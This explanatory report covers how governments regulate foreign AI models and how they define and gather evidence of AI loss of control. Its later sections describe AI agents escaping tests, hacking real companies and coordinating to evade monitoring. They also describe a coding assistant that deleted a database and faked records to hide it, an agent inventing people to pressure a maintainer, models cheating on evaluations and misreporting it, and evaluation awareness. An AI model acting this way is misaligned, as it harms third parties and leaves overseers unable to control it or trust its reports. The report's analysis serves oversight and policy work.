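# Government concern about AI loss of control and the regulation of foreign models

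## What is a foreign AI model, and what can a government do about it?

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A foreign model is one developed by an organisation based in, or controlled from, another country, wherever the model runs. Governments now make rules about both. China decides which chatbots its public may use. The United States keeps some Chinese models off government machines, and in June 2026 it cut off foreigners' access to two American models. Italy's data regulator has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Officials give several reasons for such measures, including the fear that AI might escape human control.

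Foreign models are already widely used. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in a March 2026 study by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public library of AI models.

### How a model is made

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with example answers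 and with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a file that anyone with a copy and large enough computers can run.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file containing its weights. Such a model is rarely fully open source, because the developer usually keeps the training data and code private, so outsiders cannot check what the model learned from. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the file and let other people use the model only as an online service. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) points out that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies.

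Most developers add safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The trained refusals are part of the model's weights, but the filters are separate software that the developer runs, so someone else running the model does not automatically get them. Safeguards matter more when the model works as an AI agent, taking actions such as running code or sending messages over many steps with little supervision.

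Distillation makes it harder to define a foreign model. It means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model imitates the original at a fraction of the cost. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, call distillation a legitimate technique but accuse six Chinese developers of using it on an industrial scale to copy American models, against the terms of use. Ferrari notes that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has disclosed that some of the training of its open-weight model Inkling drew on a model from Moonshot AI, one of those six developers. Inkling is American by the definition above. A regulator who wants to restrict foreign models still has to decide how much training drawn from a foreign model makes a model foreign, which can't be settled by testing the model file.

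### Three routes into a country

Suppose a Dutch freight company wants help answering customers' emails and picks DeepSeek, whose Chinese developer offers an app and also publishes the weights.

At first the staff use the app. Everything they paste in, including customers' names and addresses, goes directly to servers in China. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, by the legal scholar Christakis, shows that DeepSeek acknowledges this in its privacy policy. *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*, from Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate, lists typed text, uploaded files and chat history among the things the app collects. DeepSeek can change the model overnight or shut the service down, and a government with power over DeepSeek can make it do either. Governments other than China's can also interrupt a service. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed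 Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both worldwide, as the Washington Examiner recounts in *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). The app is the easiest route for a Dutch regulator to see because it has a named company behind it, a published privacy policy and a listing in the app stores.

Next the company wants its own software to draft the replies. The software can send each email to DeepSeek through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. If the servers are DeepSeek's, the data still goes to China and DeepSeek still controls the model. But because the model's weights are public, a cloud provider in Europe or America can run it on its own machines and sell access. According to TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI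 and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk*, the San Francisco start-up Lindy moved some of its work from Anthropic to DeepSeek in this way, using a US provider to keep the data in the country.

Finally, the company downloads the weights and runs them in its own server room, so the emails never leave the building. DeepSeek can no longer alter, withdraw or repair the copy, and if someone finds a flaw, the company has to install a corrected version itself. Even an industry letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The regulator sees almost nothing. After a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a firm can download a model once, rename it and build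 it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The freight company no longer uses DeepSeek's servers, but its copy of the model keeps whatever training put into the weights. According to Christakis, the model still complies readily with malicious requests, censors political content, and is vulnerable to agent hijacking, an attack in which instructions hidden in the material an agent reads make it serve the attacker. The company also loses DeepSeek's own filters. Downloading a model adds another risk. Hugging Face lists more than a thousand models derived from DeepSeek's R1, and the security firm Protect AI found unsafe variants among them that could run arbitrary code on the user's machine, though it found no vulnerabilities in the official weights.

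A model's size limits who can take this last route. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. A large company can run a model that size, but a laptop user has to run a much smaller one. The smaller model is often distilled from the large one and may behave differently. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that when researchers asked a DeepSeek model about Uyghur detention camps, they got the answer that there was no evidence the camps existed. From a model distilled from it, they got the answer that the evidence showed internment.

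### What a government can do

The table compares seven powers across the three routes. The API column is for cases where the foreign developer runs the servers. If a local cloud provider runs them, domestic law binds that provider directly.

| Power | App or website run abroad | API run abroad | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or licensing: a provider must file details or get permission before offering a model to the public | Yes, if the government will block those who refuse | Yes, mainly through local firms that build on it | Only where someone offers the public a service built on them |
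| Output control: rules on what a model may say, or on the political and factual slant of its answers | Yes | Yes | Binds the local operator, who can retrain the model; private use escapes notice |
| Data-protection order: a command to stop collecting or storing residents' data | Yes | Yes | No flow abroad to stop |
| Procurement ban: a rule on what public bodies and their suppliers may use | Yes, within government | Yes, within government | Yes, within government, if the rule covers files |
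| Trade blacklist: a list of foreign firms that domestic companies may supply only under licence | Indirectly, by denying the developer chips and software | Indirectly, in the same way | No effect on copies already published |
| Export control: a rule that requires permission to transfer a technology abroad | Yes, but only for the developer's home government | Yes, but only for the developer's home government | Only before publication |
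| Testing without binding force | Yes, though the developer can change the model afterwards | Yes, with the same weakness | Yes, on the exact file that people run |

Most restrictions on Chinese models so far fall under the first two columns. An exception is the US Department of Energy, which extended its ban in August 2025 to downloaded model files on its own systems, according to *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation*, from the trade site Compare the Cloud. The department could do this because it owns the machines. Even an app can be hard to block. When Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their stores, both declined, according to Christakis.

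Sources disagree about whether a government could ban downloaded weights outright. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, questions whether a ban would work because copies sit on public repositories and file-sharing networks, companies can run them on machines with no internet connection, and retraining blurs the line between foreign and domestic models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these. Each argument seems right about different users. A ban aimed at platforms and cloud providers would hamper a business that needs rented servers for a trillion-weight model, but it would do little about a small model already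 on somebody's laptop.

Blacklists and export controls affect foreign models indirectly. The main American blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, and controlled exports to the foreign organisations on it need a licence. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is on the list, but its newest model is still free to download. Only the foreign government can use export controls on a foreign model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing is apparently considering export limits that would cover open-weight models. Washington had a rule on exporting model weights but began to rescind it in May 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

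Four official bodies matter most in what follows. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models and is responsible for assessing the adoption of foreign ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most capable models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and collects developers' summaries of the training data.

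### Five different worries

Officials who want to restrict a foreign model may have any of five concerns, and the freight company's move from the app to its own servers affects each one differently.

The concern about data leaving the country is that a foreign company or its government will obtain what people type into a model. This concern disappears when the company using the model runs the weights itself.

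One concern is political slant, where a model's answers follow the line of its developer's government. Moving the model to other servers doesn't remove the slant, because much of it is in the weights, but the distilled DeepSeek model suggests that retraining can reduce it.

Misuse is the concern that people will deliberately use a model to do harm, with the model doing what its user wants. Moving to downloaded weights makes misuse harder to prevent because users can strip out the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says that doing this to Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

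Dependence is the concern that a country will come to rely on models whose supply, price or terms a rival can change. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing acts. Downloading a model helps only in part, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but the next version may have a more expensive licence or never be released. The House committee found that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

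Loss of control differs from the other four because the danger comes from what the AI system itself does when people can no longer direct or stop it. Official definitions disagree on how severe and lasting that must be. The concept applies wherever the developer is based. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had gone rogue and hacked into Hugging Face. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how American models attacked an American company and a Chinese open-weight model helped with the defence. No restriction on foreign models would have prevented the attack.

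Whether a model's weights are public affects the risk of loss of control more directly than the developer's nationality does. If a model with published weights turns out to be able to evade monitoring, anyone who builds on those weights gets a model with the same ability, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies. This applies equally to the open-weight models that the American companies OpenAI and Meta have released.

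## What do governments mean by loss of control?

Official definitions of loss of control differ widely in how much they cover. One American bill's definition would include an AI assistant ignoring an instruction, while probably nothing that has happened so far would meet the definition that an international panel of scientists adopted.

### The official wordings

The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because the definition concerns a risk, it applies before anything has gone wrong. The Code lists possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and misalignment with human intent. In a statement on the web page *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with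 the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, treats loss of control mainly as a kind of incident that has already happened. AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" but does not define loss of control. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments narrowed some incident categories to those that actually result in harm, and the injury condition appears to result from those amendments.

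Two other parts of SB 53 partly fill the gap. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the foreseeable risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count as an incident, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

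The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from July, follows California's list closely but shortens the entry to "Loss of control of such model". It drops the injury condition and, like California's list, does not define loss of control, so the phrase could cover a great deal or very little depending on who interprets it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the broadest wording, in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill they introduced that September. An AI system creates a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any one of seven things:

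- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- breaks rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without permission;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last of the seven items mentions harm. The layout makes each item an alternative, although a court might apply the harm condition to the other six because of the word "otherwise". Attempts also count. The senators put weaponisation by a foreign adversary in its own category, which distinguishes the danger of an AI system that nobody controls from that of one that a rival controls.

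The 2025 International AI Safety Report has the most demanding definition of loss of control, in which at least one general-purpose system ends up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote this wording in their comparison of definitions for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities drawn up by scientists, used nearly the same words in 2025. Its new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), has a section on assessing the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

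UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, publishes the report containing this definition with the support of more than 30 nations, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. That gives the definition some official standing in Britain but no legal force, since the report reviews research and imposes no duties.

| Text | Must the AI act against its developers' intent? | Must the loss be permanent? | Do today's failures count? | Does gradual human dependence count? |
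|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | No, misalignment is one possible cause | No | Read literally, yes, but the impact must be large | Unclear |
| SB 53 | "Evading" control implies it; "loss of control" has no definition | No | Rarely, without death or injury | Hardly |
| US Senate bill | Yes, in six of the seven cases | No | Yes | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 wording | No | Nearly: no clear way back | No | Yes |

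Suppose a hospital uses an AI system for scheduling. The system does exactly what its makers intended, but after some years the staff can't switch it off without endangering patients. On a natural reading of the EU definition, this is loss of control, because people have lost the ability to shut the system down. The Senate bill's definition requires disobedience, so it doesn't cover this system, which has broken no rule and followed every instruction.

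The Code's appendix lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a trait that contributes to a systemic risk but is not essential to it. The essential traits are that the risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. These requirements limit how many of today's failures count. Stix and colleagues point out that an OpenAI agent once bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, and that the user had plainly failed to "reliably direct" it. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, since one unwanted purchase does not affect the EU market. That seems right, but it means that the size of the impact, rather than the definition of loss of control, decides most cases.

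The texts differ most on whether gradual dependence on AI counts as loss of control. The 2025 report distinguishes active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Gradual dependence is the passive kind. California's catastrophic-risk test excludes it by requiring a single incident, and the senators' list includes only things an AI system does. The EU wording is ambiguous. If every bank in Europe came to rely on one model, officials could still order it shut down, but doing so would be ruinous, and the Code leaves open whether officials would then have the "ability" to shut it down.

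### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to get past the disagreement by looking at scenarios. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and kept the passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Each passage also had to fit at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios. They then dropped those too vague for them to put a dollar cost on the outcome, which left 12.

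They describe each scenario by two measures. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the damage it has already set going. Repairing what is broken doesn't come into it. From these measures they derive three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily.
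- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: damage of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded loss of control and four are strict loss of control, all ending in extinction. None is a deviation, and the researchers conclude that the term "loss of control" should not cover deviations.

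In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The user found out and contained the damage, so both severity and persistence were low. Stix and colleagues class the incident as a deviation.

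In "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario imagined by Kalra and Boudreaux, organisations across the economy adopt an AI system for cybersecurity, and by 2027 it is everywhere. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security, treats slow humans as a risk and locks administrators out. Hospitals and ports can barely operate. People pull systems offline, but the AI persists in firmware and backups, and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost by imagining two past hurricanes striking the whole United States. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output, and the same share of US output would be $25.4 trillion. Scaling up Hurricane Sandy gave $1.28 trillion, and the average of the two figures is $13.3 trillion.

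They convert costs to a scale of 0 to 100 with a logarithm, so that each tenfold rise in cost adds the same number of points:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion line falls at 62. CyberChain Reaction scores 89, well inside the bounded range, and extinction, which they price at $543.5 trillion, scores almost exactly 100. They give no cost for the deleted database, but even a loss of $1 million would score only 41. Because the scale is logarithmic, large errors in the cost estimates change the scores little. The two hurricane figures differ by a factor of twenty but score 82 and 91.

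Near the line, assumptions matter more. One of the eight bounded scenarios is an email assistant that slowly makes people anxious and distrustful of one another. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would raise the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder by one percentage point, which costs $6.3 billion a year in treatment. At a fifth of a point the cost would be under $1.3 billion and the same story would be a deviation. (It is also a story of gradual harm, although they leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their study.)

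A more serious weakness is that they use the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. They acknowledge this and consider it close enough for these 12 scenarios, but it puts every scenario on a diagonal line, so the second axis adds no information. An AI system that had copied itself onto servers around the world and had so far done nothing else would be extremely persistent but not yet severe. A regulator would very much want to know about it, but a scale that measures persistence by damage done would place it near the bottom.

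The case for excluding deviations is also weaker than it seems. People who write scenarios about AI tend to write about disasters, so small events may be missing from the 12 scenarios because writers don't find them worth writing about. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and that it may be hard to pinpoint when control was lost.

### Control as staying within limits

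*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an older way of thinking about control, used by engineers who work on aircraft and power stations. In this method, a controller is meant to keep a system within limits called safety constraints, and control is lost when the system leaves those limits. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, and then looks for unsafe actions and their possible causes. The cause may be a fault in the controller or in the sensors that inform it, or a delay between the two.

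A Dutch freight company that uses a DeepSeek model to draft its emails might set a constraint that a clerk must approve any email that sends out a customer's address. If the clerk gets 900 drafts a day and approves them all unread, the company can lose control even though the model does exactly what its developers trained it to do. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can be unsafe even when every part works as intended. The analysis does not depend on the model's intentions or country of origin.

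The method suits a regulator who oversees a particular use, such as a power grid, where people can agree on the limits beforehand. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can write constraints for uses they haven't thought of. Barrett and colleagues worked through a simple arrangement with one controller and left out systems of many AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They call it an open question whether the framework would work for AI at or above human level.

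### Seven warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They focus more on what comes before the loss than on the moment it happens. Their definition is broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control. If a freight company's AI agent stops obeying the company but a cloud provider can still switch off the server, control has been lost under their definition but not under the report's.

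Their method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts drew up lists of things that would precede an attack, such as a build-up of equipment, and watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control an indicator, and documented evidence of that behaviour an indication. They propose seven indicators:

- Scheming: covertly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to comply.
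- Manipulation: finding vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings and exploiting them.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining tools, permissions, data or human help beyond what operators allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training. A chatbot that developers train for high user ratings, for example, may learn to agree with everyone.
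- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

The list comes with six warning levels. At level 0 nobody has seen any indications, and at level 1 they occur only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 the means of control have failed and harm is spreading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached.

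Their leading example shows how hard that would be. They see three indicators in the behaviour of the assistant that deleted the database (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and the case also involved concealment and real harm. If any one item in the description of level 4 is enough, the world is already at "severe" because of a mishap that one company quickly contained. If level 4 requires every item, the incident belongs at level 2 because it was isolated. The wording allows both readings, and a government that tied emergency powers to these levels would have to choose one.

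### When would a regulator act?

The definitions would prompt action at very different points in CyberChain Reaction. The EU's applies first, because a developer under the Code has to consider the risk before release, but at that stage the scenario is still a forecast that the developer may think far-fetched. In 2027, as hospitals and banks hand their security over to the AI system, only the idea of passive loss of control comes close to describing what is happening. In 2028, the system meets the test in the US Senate bill as soon as it locks out an administrator without permission. California's incident category applies once a patient dies or is injured because a hospital has stalled, if the system runs on a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report's definition fits later still, when engineers shut the system down and find the AI in the backups.

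The senators' bill sets such an early threshold for loss of control that it could cover ordinary software bugs. It defines an AI system as any model, program or tool in the field of AI, so a spam filter that discards a customer's invoice against its operator's rules is arguably a loss-of-control scenario. The bill's testing programme excludes spam filters because it covers only systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the bill would still put a frontier model that misreads a request in the same category as one that sabotages its own shutdown. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study by Stix and colleagues, warns that failing to distinguish degrees of loss of control leads both to overreaction to minor failures and to poor preparation for serious ones.

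How much the breadth of a definition matters depends on how the definition is used. The senators would use theirs to collect data on how likely such events are, and breadth is useful for that purpose. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, even if the pilot recovers a moment later, and investigators can learn from the recoveries. But a definition this broad would be unworkable as grounds for withdrawing a model from the market, because every model would qualify.

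Narrow definitions, by contrast, leave out too much. If a frontier model copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, neither SB 53's entry on loss of control nor its entry on stolen or leaked weights would apply, because both require death or injury. The case would count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. The assistant that deleted the database would not meet that condition, because it deceived a customer rather than its developer. A regulator who waits until there is "no clear path to regaining control" is worse off, because by then an order to stop or correct the system no longer works. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond.

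Governments should probably use different definitions of loss of control for different powers, with a broad one for recording incidents, a stricter one for restricting a model, and the strictest for emergencies. This works for a closed model because its developer can withdraw it as evidence accumulates. An open-weight model can only be withheld before publication, when there are no incidents to record and the regulator has only test results to go on. If the developer is in another country, the regulator may not have the test results either.

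## What evidence do governments have that AI could escape human control?

By late 2026 governments had evidence of several cases in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems or tried to deceive real people, although nobody had told them to. None was a lasting loss of control, because the agents ran on computers that their operators could switch off. Officials had much less evidence at the start of the year. In January the law firm CMS reported in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that UK AISI had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities.

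The cases come from cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the tester asks an agent to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. Testers want to learn what an attacker could do with the model, so they usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards.

### The incidents of July 2026

The most serious intrusion began in a test that OpenAI ran on its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and searched other companies' systems for answers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 production servers,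 took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had set the agents separate tasks, but they left one another notes on an improvised message board, divided up the work and began to call themselves a "swarm". Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they had read the public version of the test's code and wrongly concluded that the flag would not be enough. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a different agent posted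 "GO".

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after another alert. It then quarantined the research model's weights and paused some training. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have raised the alarm more than a day before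 the agents reached Hugging Face.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic had run the tests with an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with it. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company it mistook for the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. The two organisations Anthropic was able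 to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and opened talks with METR, an independent testing organisation, about an outside investigation.

The British government has first-hand evidence, because one of the incidents happened in its own laboratory. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. In the worst of them, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to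 approve it, but the maintainer refused.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm but acknowledge that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

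Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI disclosed two further escapes on the same day as UK AISI's announcement, including one in which an agent broke into a real website. According to Axios, Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

### The Kimi K3 case

Another incident, in August, involved a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing how well the model could defend computer systems. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a configuration error had left internet access open. The model found the open connection, downloaded the test's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution, but it did not attack anybody.

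Frontier, not the British government, ran this test, using UK AISI's open-source testing toolkit, Inspect. Several reports obscured this. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* describes the model breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) "from the UK government's AI Security Institute". OECD's AI-generated summary, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, places the tests in Britain. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities in a separate evaluation, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published.

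It is also unclear how far the software's settings were to blame. Forkast explains that Inspect uses no sandbox unless the tester chooses one, and that the sandbox it offers restricts internet access when it generates its own configuration. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, accepts that the sandbox leaked but argues that Kimi K3 exploited the leak because it lacks the internal guardrails of other models. That comparison is hard to defend because UK AISI had just found the leading American models doing much the same thing.

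### Cheating, and knowing about the test

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking a test's rules or going outside its scope. One common kind is searching the internet for the solution. The researchers used another AI model to flag attempts in the record of each run. All five models tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs.

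These figures are lower bounds, because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more, which the institute takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability. That is mildly encouraging, because developers can change how they train models. But a shortcut that is harmless in a weak model could do harm in a stronger one. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems.

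All such results are harder to interpret if a model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave better than it would elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), by Britain's AISI, concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend.

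Anthropic's November figures for Mythos 5.2 come from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a government can't tell how far to discount a good test result.

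### Early loss of control, or badly run tests?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. Anthropic sees its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It found no model pursuing its own goal. The models had been told to attack and believed, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* likewise describes an agent that pursued its assigned objective far beyond what the researchers intended.

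Reactions varied more outside the companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the announcements were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That might explain an announcement by OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't explain well why UK AISI made one, since it sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate. After the first two disclosures, another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, did not think they established a pattern across the industry, but it no longer considered the risk hypothetical.

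The incidents differ in how well they fit the claim that bad test design was to blame.

| Test | Did agents break through a barrier to reach the internet? | Did a mistake in the set-up contribute? | Did any agent carry on after recognising a real target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Yes | Gaps in monitoring did | Yes |
| Anthropic and Irregular | No | Yes, internet access was open by mistake | Yes, in four of six runs |
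| UK AISI | No, access was open on purpose | In some runs, the task instructions were faulty | Uncertain |
| Frontier Security (Kimi K3) | No | Yes, internet access was open by mistake | It attacked no real target |

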